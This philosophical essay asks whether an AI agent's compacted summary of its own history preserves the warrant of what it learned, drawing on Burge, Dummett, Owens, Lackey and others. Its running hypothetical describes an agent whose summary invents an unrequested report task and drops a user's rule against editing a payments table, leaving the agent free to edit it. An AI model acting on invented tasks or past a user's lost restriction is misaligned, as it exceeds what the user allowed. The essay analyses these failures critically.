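# Does an AI agent's summary of its own history keep the warrant of what it learned? Preservationism about memory and its critics

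## Warrant, memory and the summaries AI agents write of their own work

Most of what people believe is something they learned earlier. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, asks what gives them the right, or warrant, to go on believing it, especially when they no longer remember how they learned it. The standard answer is preservationism, the view that a belief kept in memory keeps the warrant it already had. Many preservationists add that memory creates no new warrant. Tyler Burge, Michael Dummett and David Owens have defended versions of the view, and Jennifer Lackey has argued against it with counterexamples.

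The same question now arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and taking the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. Some agents run for hours, and the record of their work outgrows what the model can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model writes a short summary that replaces the record, and the agent continues from there. The agent then acts on statements whose grounds it can no longer see. Either such a statement keeps the support the agent once had for it, or the agent now holds a new and perhaps weaker belief based on the summary. Theories of memory should bear on which is true.

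### An agent and its summary

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program with failing tests. The agent lists the program's folders, finds the file that handles dates, and reads the error messages. In a scratch copy, it undoes a recent change to the date format, sees the failures disappear, and concludes that the change caused them. Later it runs the full set of tests, and 3 of 212 fail. Subsequent output shows that this run used an outdated build, a version of the program older than the one being repaired. Meanwhile, the user has added an instruction not to edit the payments table in the database. The record then grows too long, and a model summarises it.

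| In the summary | In the history |
|---|---|
| The path of the file that handles dates | The same path, in a folder listing |
| "The date-format change causes the failures" | The same conclusion, with the error messages and the scratch-copy trial that led to it |
| "3 of 212 tests fail" | The same count, and a later output showing that the run used an outdated build |
| "Send the user a report" | Nothing: nobody asked for a report |
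| No mention | The user's rule against editing the payments table |

The case is hypothetical, but its faults are common. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) traced failed runs to invented tasks of this kind. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) observed summaries dropping rules that the agent could not otherwise recover.

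### How compaction works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another sequence. Anything the agent has found out about this particular program therefore has to go into the model's input on every call. That input has a maximum length, called the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that nearly all popular agents share. The agent sends the model its instructions and everything that has happened so far. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool. The agent runs the tool, adds the reply and the tool's output to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model.

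Their worked example is similar to the one above. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix an error in main.py. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, but the long test output pushes the record past the limit, so some of it must be cut. The agent may never finish the repair if the summary keeps the decision about the fix but omits the test output, and it may forget that it had decided on a fix if the summary keeps the output but omits the decision.

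Tools start compaction somewhat before the window is full. In May 2026 the default trigger in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the documentation for its Claude models, was 150,000 tokens. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of nine-tenths of the window. At that point the software asks a model for a summary, and what follows is easiest to see in the notation of Min and Chen. At the $t$-th compaction the model's input has four parts:

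- $P$, the fixed prompt, which holds the standing instructions and the user's task and which no compaction touches;
- $M_{t-1}$, the previous summary, empty the first time round;
- $H_t$, the history since the previous compaction;
- $R_t$, the latest action and its output, kept word for word.

A model writes a new summary $M_t$. The software then deletes $M_{t-1}$ and $H_t$, and the agent continues from $P$, $M_t$ and $R_t$. When the window fills again, the model writes the next summary, $M_{t+1}$, from $M_t$ and whatever has happened since. So information about the agent's first hour of work reaches the third summary only through the first and then the second.

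The full history often survives in storage, but the agent does not work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues explain this by the money and time it would take. With Claude Fable 5, writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and an agent that always went back to the full record would have to do this for every query.

Systems differ in what they keep fixed, and so in which of the user's words are kept whatever the summary says. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents with compaction, retains the original task prompt and the last exchange. Salle and colleagues tested agents in a tool that places the summary in a fresh context with only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and an order to continue, so even a rule in the user's opening message lasts only if the summary restates it. In the running example, the request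 to repair the program is part of $P$ and is therefore kept. The payments rule came mid-task in an ordinary message, so once it is no longer in the latest turns, it lasts only if the summary includes it.

Min and Chen call each short statement in a summary an entry, and they count an entry as supported if an output from the agent's environment, or the previous summary, establishes its content. The file path is supported. "Send the user a report" is unsupported in the first summary, but if the next summary copies it, it becomes supported because it appears in the previous one. An entry can therefore be supported without deserving any trust, since support depends only on where the entry came from one step back.

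Compaction also erases differences between histories. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, argues that because a summary leaves things out, two different histories $H_1$ and $H_2$ can have the same summary, $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$, and an agent that has only the summary cannot work out which history was its own. Suppose a second agent's test run used the current build and also produced 3 failures out of 212. Both agents now read "3 of 212 tests fail". The second agent had excellent grounds for this and the first agent's grounds were undermined an hour ago, but neither can tell from the summary which position it is in. Philosophers of memory disagree about whether, in such cases, a past the thinker has forgotten can still bear on what she may reasonably believe.

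The model that did the work does not always write the summary. Self-summary is the default in most agent tools, according to Salle and colleagues, who also tried using a smaller model. Docker has a setting for a separate summariser, meant to be cheaper and faster, and according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can supply their own. The choice of summariser affects how well the agent performs. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the agent solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with those of another Qwen model.

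Who writes the summary also matters philosophically, since reading another model's summary seems closer to accepting testimony than to remembering. The wording of the prompt doesn't settle which is happening, because the same procedure can be described either way depending on who drafted the prompt. In Anthropic's default prompt, the summary is for the agent that writes it, "so you can continue to make progress". The prompt in *RECAP* is also added to the working agent's own conversation, but it describes the result as "a handoff summary for another agent".

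All of this concerns summaries in ordinary language. OpenAI also offers a form of compaction whose output its documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Nobody can read that output entry by entry, and questions about what an entry inherits hardly apply to it.

### Beliefs, human and otherwise

"Belief" here means a state that the agent relies on in reasoning and action. In this sense, an agent believes that the file is at the recorded path if it opens the file there and plans its next step on that assumption. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs in any fuller sense. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models have the steady dispositions to act that belief also requires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing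 beliefs to language models so long as "belief" is understood in a metaphysically undemanding way, and urges more caution about ascribing consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, proposes a separate, starred word for belief without any commitment to consciousness, which is close to the sense used here.

The epistemology of memory "has been the epistemology of human memory", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* puts it. This report therefore applies Burge's and Lackey's views to agents' summaries itself, except where it names a source. The difference between human memory and an agent's summary may be smaller than it looks, since rewriting alone does not separate them. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, human memory selects, expands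 what it has selected, mixes in background information and generates a new representation at the moment of recall. Philosophers long pictured memory as a storehouse that returns what was put in, which would mean that a summary that rewrites everything is hardly memory at all, but psychologists abandoned that picture during the twentieth century.

### Warrant, justification and defeat

Warrant, in Burge's usage, is whatever gives a thinker the right to hold a belief, and it includes both justification and entitlement. A thinker has a justification when she has reasons for the belief. For example, a detective who has matched the fingerprints and found the receipt can say why she suspects the butler. A thinker has an entitlement when she may rely on a source without having any reason for relying on it. A small child who sees a cup on the table is entitled to believe it is there, although she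 has no argument that eyesight is trustworthy and could not follow one. Most other authors call both kinds of warrant "justification."

When the agent uses the file path in its summary, it usually has no evidence in view that its summaries are accurate. It may still be warranted in using the path, either because the reasons it had before compaction still count or because it is entitled to rely on its summary, much as the child is entitled to rely on her eyes. Otherwise it has no warrant, and if the path is correct, the agent is right only by luck.

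A thinker can lose the justification for a belief while still holding it. Prima facie justification makes a belief justified overall unless the thinker has a reason to doubt the belief or its grounds, which is called a defeater. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but your friends, as a prank, give you convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. If you go on believing that Plato taught Aristotle, your belief is true but no longer justified. A misleading defeater removes justification just as a sound one does. A weak one may not, as in another example from the same entry, where Billy knows that there is a cookie on the table even though he has some reason to suspect that his sister modelled one out of clay.

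Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, and the prank about Plato supplies one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, in this instance, fails to support the belief. The news about the outdated build is an undercutting defeater. It gives the agent no reason to think that a different number of tests fail, and the current program might well fail exactly three, but it removes the agent's grounds for saying so. A summary can easily leave this news out, because the count still makes sense without it.

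Epistemologists also distinguish having good reasons for a belief from basing the belief on them. Suppose a juror hears testimony that establishes the defendant's guilt, but judges him guilty because he dislikes the man's face. The juror has propositional justification, meaning he has good reasons to believe the defendant guilty, whether or not he uses them. His belief lacks doxastic justification because it does not rest on those reasons. Likewise, an agent with the scratch-copy trial in its history has propositional justification for blaming the date-format change even before it draws a conclusion. If it bases its conclusion on the trial, its belief is also doxastically justified. If it reaches the same conclusion on a hunch that date bugs are common, its belief is not doxastically justified, though the sentence in its summary will be identical.

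### Three theses called preservationism

Frise complains, with some reason, that philosophers have attached one name to several claims and then refuted whichever was weakest. He separates three:

1. Preservationism proper: if a thinker forms a justified belief at one time and keeps it in memory until a later time, the belief is prima facie justified at the later time.
2. Anti-generativism: if memory gives a thinker prima facie justification for a belief, all of that justification came originally from some source other than memory, at an earlier time.
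3. Preservationism with an asterisk: the first thesis holds, and in addition an unjustified belief that the thinker keeps remains unjustified, other things being equal.

The first thesis is intuitive. Frise believes that fainting goats exist but cannot recall how he learned this. This is a case of forgotten evidence, and most people would say that his belief is still justified. If beliefs lost their justification whenever people forgot the evidence for them, very little of anyone's general knowledge would be left. The thesis also follows from theories that otherwise have little in common. Reliabilists, who tie justification to processes that tend to produce true beliefs, generally accept it because they think memory is reliable. Epistemic conservatives accept it because they think that already believing something is some reason to continue. Frise rejects the thesis, but he describes it as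 an orthodoxy that had gone unchallenged for over forty years.

A philosopher can accept anti-generativism, the thesis that memory never creates justification, and still hold that memory loses much of the justification beliefs had. Conversely, one can hold that retained beliefs keep their justification and that memory sometimes adds more. Michael Huemer takes this second kind of position. He attacks the combination of the first two theses by attacking the second, and his own theory implies the first. Matthew McGrath similarly argues against the asterisked thesis's clause about unjustified beliefs while holding a conservatism that implies the first thesis. An argument "against preservationism" may therefore not challenge the claim that matters most for a summary, which is that information stored with good grounds keeps them.

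The first thesis also doesn't settle how much justification survives. Owens, according to Frise, thinks a belief kept in memory is at least as well justified as it was at first, while Huemer thinks the justification eventually fades. The disagreement matters to an agent deciding whether to recheck an entry before acting on it.

The theses have different implications for the running example. Preservationism proper supports the file path and the conclusion about the date format. The agent had justified beliefs about both, and if carrying an entry in a summary counts as keeping a belief, both are still prima facie justified, with the date format a plain case of forgotten evidence. That condition is far from certain, because a person can retain a belief without reading it off a page, whereas the agent does something very like reading it off a page at every call.

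Preservationism proper doesn't apply to the invented task, "send the user a report", because there was no earlier justified belief to preserve. But according to anti-generativism, if nothing before the summary supported the belief that the user wants a report, storing that belief in memory cannot justify it. The agent could still acquire justification in another way, for instance if the summary counts as evidence in its own right, like a note found on a desk.

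The theses differ most over the test count. The agent's belief that 3 of 212 tests fail was justified when the run finished. Later output undercut it, and compaction then removed that output. This is a case of forgotten defeat, in which the belief remains but the reason against it is lost. Preservationism proper implies that the belief is still prima facie justified, because it was justified when the agent formed it. The thesis doesn't settle whether the belief is justified overall, which depends on whether a defeater still counts after the agent has lost it. The clause about unjustified beliefs implies that the belief is still unjustified, because it was unjustified just before compaction. A philosopher who accepts the first claim but rejects the second may have to say that the agent's epistemic position improved because its summary was careless.

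None of the three applies to the payments rule, because they concern beliefs that a thinker keeps, and the agent has not kept this one. The agent can now edit the table without going against anything in its input.

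## Burge, Dummett and Owens: memory passes warrant on without adding any

Preservationism gets its strongest support from mathematics, because nobody can hold a long proof in mind all at once. Descartes wrote that in a long deduction we know the last link connects with the first, although we only remember having gone through the links between. He granted that long deductions are more open to error than what we grasp at a glance, but he still counted their results as knowledge. Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) starts from this passage.

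According to *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, the American epistemologist Roderick Chisholm held that a thinker who works through a long series of steps has to rely on memory, and therefore does not know the result a priori. A warrant is a priori if none of its force comes from particular sense experiences. We know a priori that 5 + 7 = 12, but we need experience to find out that the car needs washing. If Chisholm is right, most mathematical knowledge is not a priori.

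### Using a step again

A short proof that $n^2 - 1$ is divisible by 8 when $n$ is odd illustrates what Burge objects to.

1. Since $n$ is odd, $n = 2k + 1$ for some whole number $k$.
2. So $n^2 - 1 = 4k^2 + 4k = 4k(k + 1)$.
3. Of two consecutive whole numbers one is even, so $k(k + 1)$ is even.
4. So $4k(k + 1)$ is four times an even number, and $n^2 - 1$ is divisible by 8.

By step 4 the thinker has stopped attending to the algebra in step 2, but she uses its result all the same. Suppose that in doing so she is really relying on a premise about her memory. Then step 2 can't stand in the proof as it is, and something like this has to replace it:

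- 2a. The thinker seems to remember establishing that $n^2 - 1 = 4k(k + 1)$.
- 2b. What she seems to remember establishing is usually true.
- 2c. So, probably, $n^2 - 1 = 4k(k + 1)$.

Premise 2a is about one person's mental history, and she knows 2b, if she knows it at all, from experience of how reliable her memory has been. A theorem about odd numbers would then rest partly on psychology and be only probable. Since every proof too long to take in at once reuses earlier steps, every such proof would be empirical. The replacement also fails to solve the original problem, because going from 2a to 2c takes time too. By 2c the thinker is relying on her memory of having accepted 2a, and would need a further premise about that memory.

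Burge answers that relying on memory differs from using premises about memory. He writes, "Any reasoning in time must use memory" (quoted by his critics Christensen and Kornblith, 1997, in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*), but holds that not all reasoning needs premises about memory or the past. He accepts that memory can fail. If the thinker misremembers step 2, her proof fails, as it also does if she is drunk, but neither her accurate memory nor her sobriety is a premise of the proof.

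Burge calls memory purely preservative when it keeps a step of a proof available, together with the thinker's commitment to it, and adds no statement of its own. Substantive memory does add a statement, and only this use of memory brings experience into the proof. A thinker uses it when she supports a result by arguing that she worked it out on Tuesday and is careful with algebra. She may have to argue this way if she has some special reason to distrust her memory.

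Burge put the point more generally in 2003. He held that all inference, theoretical or practical, presupposes that a thinker can invoke an earlier step again "with unchanged warrant" (quoted in Matthen, *Is Memory Preservation?*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, if memory did not preserve the warrant, the thinker would have to acquire it again each time she used the step, and reasoning over time would be impossible.

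This is a good argument about reasoning, but it covers less than preservationists need. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, points out that a claim about memory within an extended argument implies nothing about a belief that someone formed years ago and now simply has, because no train of thought connects the two occasions. Burge extended the claim to such beliefs anyway, and McGrath thinks he had to. If warrant survived only because the original reasons were still somewhere in the thinker's mind, she would need new reasons as soon as she forgot the old ones, which is the result Burge most wants to avoid. So what matters for him is that she has kept the belief, whether or not she has reasoned with it since.

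In Burge's theory, reliability supports the wider claim. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that a thinker is entitled to rely on a capacity such as eyesight or memory only if it is in fact reliable, at least when it is working normally in normal conditions. The child who sees a cup on the table would not be entitled to her belief if her visual system produced experiences of cups at random.

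### Dummett on channels

Unlike Burge, who approaches memory through proof, Dummett approaches it through conversation. In *Testimony and Memory*, Dummett (1993) says that testimony is not a source of knowledge, "and still less" a ground for it. It transmits knowledge that someone acquired in another way. Suppose Ana watches the noon ferry leave and tells Ben, who still remembers it on Friday. Ana's eyesight was the source of the knowledge. Her telling Ben passed it to him, and his memory kept it until Friday, but neither added evidence about the ferry.

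Dummett then uses the analogy between memory and testimony against sceptics who trust their own memory but think it unreasonable to believe something merely because someone said so. He thinks the two are so alike that if being told is not enough, remembering should not be enough either, and hardly anyone will accept that. He adds that we should treat lying as an abnormality in the use of language, because otherwise words could not mean what they do.

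The argument is aimed at people who already trust memory, so it has no force against someone willing to doubt both memory and testimony. It also depends heavily on a close analogy between the two, which later philosophers, most directly David James Barnett, have attacked. Dummett's account is also limited to the transmission of knowledge, and nobody can know something false. If Ana had excellent reason to think the ferry had left, but had in fact watched a different boat, she had no knowledge to transmit, and the account does not explain what standing Ben's belief has.

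### Owens on reasons nobody can now produce

Owens starts from two claims that are each hard to give up. The first is that people rely all the time on beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten, and inquiry would stop if they had to keep retracing them. The second is that to believe something is to think it true, so a person with no grounds for thinking it true should not believe it. Owens keeps both claims by arguing that a believer needs reasons but need not be able to produce them now, whereas some philosophers drop the second claim and let a belief be justified without reasons.

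Owens holds that knowledge requires reasons. If evolution has built some piece of information into our brains, he denies that it is knowledge unless we have grounds for relying on it, even if it is true and steers our behaviour well.

Owens objects to the idea that a believer who needs reasons, but has forgotten her original ones, can rely on memory's track record instead. On this view, someone who remembers that Hitler killed himself can reason that she learned her history from good teachers and respectable books, so what she remembers of it is probably true. Owens replies that this treats memory like a Geiger counter, an instrument we may decide to trust after testing it. Nobody can test memory from a neutral position, because the tester has to remember what she claimed earlier to compare it with what she later found out.

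A more ambitious defender might argue that the best explanation of all these memories is that the world was roughly as we remember it. But that argument is long, and anyone working through it must rely on memory to know which rival explanations she has already ruled out. Owens allows that memory sometimes serves as evidence, but he thinks it usually doesn't. He borrows an example from Daniel Dennett of a case where it does. Most people will say firmly that they have never danced with a film star, but will not say whether they have ever driven more than seven miles behind a blue Chevrolet. They remember doing neither, but they would expect to remember the film star.

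Other philosophers say that memory needs no track record, because seeming to remember something is already prima facie evidence for it. John Pollock defended this view by distinguishing the memory from the belief. A man may still seem to remember that his birthday is New Year's Day long after he has decided that his memory for such things is unreliable. He has the memory without the belief, so the memory must be a distinct state, and when he has no reason to distrust it, it could support the belief as an experience does.

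Owens thinks the man has only an impression left over from an old belief, and that such impressions don't automatically deserve trust. A quiz contestant asked whether the United Nations has more than 120 members may guess "yes" on a hunch, but if he wants to form a belief, he should forget the hunch and work out the answer from what he knows. In the ordinary case, there is no separate impression. A person who asks herself what she remembers of Hitler's death finds a set of beliefs. To believe something is to have settled the question, and someone who needed her own memory as evidence would still be treating it as open.

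Owens accepts that people may go on believing what they remember unless they have reason for doubt, but denies that this is because memory gives them evidence. His explanation resembles Burge's. Someone who proves $r$ from $p$ and $q$ may have forgotten the proof by the time she uses $r$ with $s$ to prove $t$. On Owens's account, her grounds for $r$ are still the ones that led her to it, provided nothing has since cast doubt on it.

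Owens also describes how memory is supposed to pass on warrant. It holds a belief in place with a force he calls cognitive inertia. When all goes well, this force matches the strength of the original evidence, so the believer reopens the question only when she meets something strong enough to make doubt reasonable.

For Owens, a real case of memory requires that the original evidence still sustain the belief, not just that the belief match the evidence. In one of his examples, a jealous man concludes in a calm moment, on good evidence, that his partner is faithful. He knows he will soon start doubting again, so he has a hypnotist fix the belief exactly as firmly as the evidence deserves. If the hypnosis would have worked just as well without the evidence, Owens says, the man has preserved his belief but not its rationality, because the evidence explains why he went to the hypnotist but no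 longer explains why he believes.

Memory does not improve a bad belief either. Suppose a man convinced himself that Hitler was dead because he needed the comfort, and ignored evidence to the contrary. Decades later he reads that a witness has seen an elderly Hitler in South America, and he dismisses the report. Owens thinks the belief is still irrational, but that the man may be reasonable not to reconsider it, since he has no idea how he came by it and little chance of settling the matter now. McGrath rejects this distinction. He argues that rationality belongs to people, not beliefs, so if the man is rational to keep the belief, the belief itself is not irrational in some further sense. Owens's distinction is still useful to someone inspecting an agent from outside, who may want to know both whether an entry has good grounds and whether the agent could have been expected to question it.

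### What passes on, and from whom

Burge, Dummett and Owens agree that memory preserves something without adding to it, but they disagree about what it preserves. Burge says it preserves warrant, including entitlements that never involved reasons, while Dummett says it preserves knowledge. Owens says it preserves the rationality of a belief, which must go back to reasons that someone once had.

Burge and Owens also disagree about reliability. Suppose a man suffers from olfactory hallucinations, has no reason to suspect it, and believes there is a foul smell in the room. Owens thinks the man's experience justifies the belief, however unreliable his sense of smell is. On Owens's reading of Burge, which fits Graham's, Burge would deny the man an entitlement because his sense of smell is unreliable.

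All three allow that one person can pass something on to another, though on different terms. Dummett draws no line between testimony and memory. Burge defends the Acceptance Principle, according to which a person may accept what someone presents to her as true, if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his argument as being that speech is a sign of thought, thought of this kind is a sign of a rational source, and we may rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge first held that a hearer could inherit even a priori warrant in this way. Graham reports that he had given that up by 2011 and now holds that warrant from testimony is always empirical, since the hearer has to perceive the words. Burge did not withdraw the corresponding claim about memory.

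In Owens's version, a person who remembers leaves responsibility for justifying her belief to her earlier self, and a person who takes someone's word leaves it to the speaker. The hearer's belief can then rest on reasons she has never had. Barnett calls this view transmissivism and objects to it with a case about two informants. Sherlock, who is reliable, tells the hearer one thing, and Clouseau, who is unreliable, tells her another. She believes both and has no more reason to trust one than the other. If Sherlock's reasons justify her belief in what he said, it seems she could justifiably believe him while withholding belief from Clouseau, which would be flagrantly irrational given what she has to go on.

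Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, the source of this account of Barnett, distinguishes memory from testimony more sharply than Burge, Dummett or Owens does. A person who remembers has never stopped believing, and she keeps her reasons along with the belief, much as curtains keep their colour. She never has to form the belief again. A hearer has to form the belief herself, because she and the speaker are different people with beliefs of their own, and one pair of curtains cannot pass its colour to another. Longworth applies this to a single person too. A message someone leaves herself is useful because there was a gap in her believing, or in her possession of the reasons, and so it counts as testimony.

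The gap matters because forming a belief seems to require adequate reasons beforehand. If the hearer already has them, the speaker's reasons are redundant, and if she doesn't, she should not have believed as firmly as the speaker's reasons would permit. Longworth considers this a serious but not decisive difficulty for the view that testimony preserves reasons. If every belief needed reasons in advance, and having a reason meant knowing some fact, then knowing anything would require already knowing something else, either without end or in a circle. So if we know anything at all, some reasons must become available only in the act of believing.

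Longworth suggests that the reason may be the known fact itself. Someone who knows that the tree behind the curtains is a sycamore, but has forgotten how she found out, still has a conclusive reason for believing it, namely that it is a sycamore. He admits that this is puzzling, but it offers a way to deal with forgotten evidence, because a person who retains knowledge always retains at least that one reason.

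### Christensen and Kornblith's objection

Christensen and Kornblith challenge the claim that memory adds no warrant of its own, even in Burge's favourite case. They imagine Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem. She may once have proved it, taken her teacher's word for it, or accepted it from another student after considering whether he was lying. She has forgotten which, and now just remembers the theorem. They ask whether her belief is a priori.

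If her warrant for the theorem is not a priori, even if she once proved it, then relying on memory does remove a priori warrant. Burge is then wrong about proofs, since remembering a theorem seems no different in kind from remembering step 2. If her warrant is a priori however she learned the theorem, then her belief that she lives in Hinesburg is a priori too, since it rests on memory in the same way, and so are most of her other beliefs. If it depends on how she learned the theorem, then two people could share all their present beliefs, reasons and abilities, yet one would have a priori warrant and the other empirical warrant, because only one of them did a proof twenty years ago.

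In reply, Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, accepts the dependence on history. In Graham's summary, preservative memory is neutral, so a priori warrant stays a priori and empirical warrant stays empirical. Christensen and Kornblith had anticipated this answer and conceded that they had no knockdown argument against it. The dependence on history should not trouble a preservationist, who holds that the past can make a difference to warrant that no longer shows. Anyone who cannot accept it will probably also want to say that the two agents whose summaries both read "3 of 212 tests fail" are equally justified in believing it.

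Their other objection is harder to answer. Human memory differs from a storehouse in that a person's other beliefs influence what she stores and what she can retrieve. Sophie and Sam each learned, for good reasons, that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and each has forgotten the reasons. Sophie still remembers the fact only because it fits with much else that she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings. Sam remembers it only because it fits with what he has read in a crackpot's book, which doesn't discuss Columbus but claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb and found a vaccine against polio. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If they are right, the beliefs that sustain a memory contribute to its warrant, and when those beliefs are empirical, their contribution is empirical too.

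A defender of Burge can say that these other beliefs only cause the memory to last, as a diagram helps someone follow a proof without being part of it. Christensen and Kornblith think Sam's case rules this out, but that is not so clear. A woman might remember a friend's birthday only because she believes, absurdly, that the date is lucky, and few people would say that she has lost her right to her belief about the birthday. Sam's case seems worse because the crackpot's theories have not just helped him remember the claim about Columbus but have become his reason for thinking it true.

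The same conclusion follows in Owens's hypnotist example under that description, because something other than the original evidence now sustains the belief. The psychology is also less settled for beliefs like Sam's than for memories of events. Memory for events is the most clearly constructive kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Matthen's doubt that anything so simple is kept

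Matthen agrees with Burge that a person can use what he remembers without a premise about how good his memory is. A man who wants to know whether he ate enough vegetables yesterday, for example, may use the fact that he had a grilled tomato with his hamburger. But Matthen thinks the man has kept a trace, an underlying state from which the mind constructs a belief when it needs one, and denies that the belief itself is preserved or that its original warrant survives intact.

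In Matthen's best example, he believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver, until a friend told him that someone else now had the job. Matthen forgot nothing, but he went from believing that Feenie is the chef to believing that Feenie used to be. So his memory must have preserved something that could yield either belief, depending on what else he took to be true.

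The same goes for beliefs about exchange rates, unemployment and capital cities. The sentence "the unemployment rate is about six percent" expresses one claim in the year someone learns it and a different claim ten years later, and the reasons for the first are not adequate reasons for the second. To keep using the sentence, a person needs the additional premise that the rate has not changed. Matthen thinks even "7 + 5 = 12" involves an update, though an easy one, since sums do not go out of date.

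Matthen allows that this may be only a small correction to Burge. It is small for mathematics, where the extra premise can be taken for granted. It matters more for an agent, because many of its entries are in the present tense and describe things the agent itself is changing. A folder listing warrants the belief that the file was at a certain path when the listing was made. If the agent has reorganised the folders since, the entry may now be false, even if that warrant is as good as ever.

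### The copied path and the bare conclusion

In the running example, the summary kept the file path and the conclusion about the date format, but not the error messages or the trial behind that conclusion. An agent normally uses such entries as Burge's thinker uses step 2. It opens the file at that path, or looks for a way to fix the date format, without first arguing that its summaries are usually accurate. If a summary can serve as preservative memory, the agent's beliefs about the path and the date format keep the empirical warrant they had, even though the agent can no longer see the trial.

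But Burge also requires the agent to rely on a process that is reliable in normal conditions, and the two entries could differ in this respect. A summariser could be excellent at copying a path but mediocre at stating correctly what a trial showed. The agent would then be entitled to rely on the path but not on the conclusion, whether or not it could tell the difference. To find out whether the entries do differ, someone would have to count how often summaries get each kind right.

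On Dummett's view, if the agent knew where the file was and what caused the failures, it still knows both. If the trial misled it about the cause, it never knew the cause, and the summary cannot supply that knowledge.

On Owens's view, the error messages and the trial are still the grounds for the conclusion, provided they are why it entered the summary and stayed there. The hypnotist's patient shows how this could fail. Suppose the summarising model would have named the date format as the cause anyway, because date bugs are common. The entry would then be there whatever the trial had shown, and the trial would not justify the agent's reliance on it. A developer could check for this by deleting the trial from a copy of the history and rerunning the summariser to see whether it still writes the same sentence.

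The path is less prone to this problem, since a model is unlikely to guess a particular path correctly without having seen it, but the path can be miscopied. Owens considers someone who correctly learned that his car's registration ends with an A and later comes to believe that it begins with one. The man is not to blame, but his belief is unjustified because it does not connect him with any earlier self who had grounds for it. An agent that believes a miscopied path is also blameless but unjustified, for the same reason.

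If a separate model wrote the summary, Dummett would presumably say that this changes nothing, since a channel between two thinkers is as good as a channel between two times. Longworth's distinction also seems to make the separate author irrelevant, but because the summary would be testimony whoever wrote it. The call that reads a new summary no longer has the history in front of it, so the agent must take up its beliefs again from the text. That looks like reading a message left for oneself, which Longworth counts as testimony even when the same model writes and reads it.

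Burge has more reason to care who the author is. His 1997 reply bases the right to accept another's word on a connection between assertion, reason and truth. That right does not extend to a source whose outputs nobody is entitled to understand as assertions or other expressions of reason. A thermometer is presumably such a source, so its readings need some other warrant. It is disputed whether a summarising model is more like a speaker or a thermometer, so we can't simply assume that the Acceptance Principle covers its summaries.

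Burge also thinks that reasoning over time requires the thinker to retain earlier steps as her own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that her reliance on a step without this mark of ownership would not be enough to make it support her conclusion. A summary by another model might lack the mark, or might carry it falsely if the prompt tells the agent that the notes are its own. But the requirement may be too strong. *Careers and quareers* (2009), Sydney Shoemaker's reply to Burge, describes creatures like us who split in two at the age of twenty-one, after which only one of the offshoots is allowed to survive. The survivor continues the original's mental life as smoothly as any of us continues our own, and Shoemaker holds that warrant survives the split. If so, preserving warrant requires the right kind of continuity but does not require being the same thinker.

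Owens lets a believer transfer responsibility to other people, but he ties responsibility to someone who can be held to account for an unjustified belief. It is doubtful that the agent or a separate summariser can be held to account in this way, and just as doubtful when one model does both jobs. With identity and responsibility set aside, the main remaining question about a separate summariser is how accurate it is. The comparison by Li, Hou and colleagues showed that the agent's own model is not automatically more accurate.

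## Lackey and later critics: memory can create warrant

Burge, Dummett and Owens all deny that memory can add warrant to a belief. Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argues that it can. Her target is a principle with two conditions. A person knows something, or justifiably believes it, on the basis of memory only if:

1. she knew it, or justifiably believed it, at some earlier time; and
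2. she got that earlier knowledge or justification from a source other than memory, such as eyesight, reasoning or someone's word.

The second condition can't hold unless the first does, so Lackey only has to refute the first. She needs a case where someone knows something from memory now but did not know it before.

Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, the main reply to Lackey, points out that people often acquire good evidence for something they already believed for bad reasons. If a man guesses that his train leaves at nine and then reads the timetable, his unjustified belief becomes justified. No preservationist denies this, because the principle covers only beliefs held "on the basis of memory", by people who have gained no further support since they formed the belief.

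Lackey rejects a parallel principle about testimony. In *On testimony*, she tells Marshall about a student so gripped by Descartes's sceptical doubts that he no longer knows there is a café around the corner. When a passer-by asks the way, he gives her correct directions without mentioning his doubts. On Dummett's account he can't have transmitted knowledge to her, because he had none. Lackey thinks the passer-by still comes to know where the café is, since she has the student's reliable directions and none of his doubts. If memory and testimony are as alike as Dummett says, a person should similarly be able to know something through memory that she didn't know earlier because of doubts she has since lost.

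### The corrupt mayor and the reliable atheist

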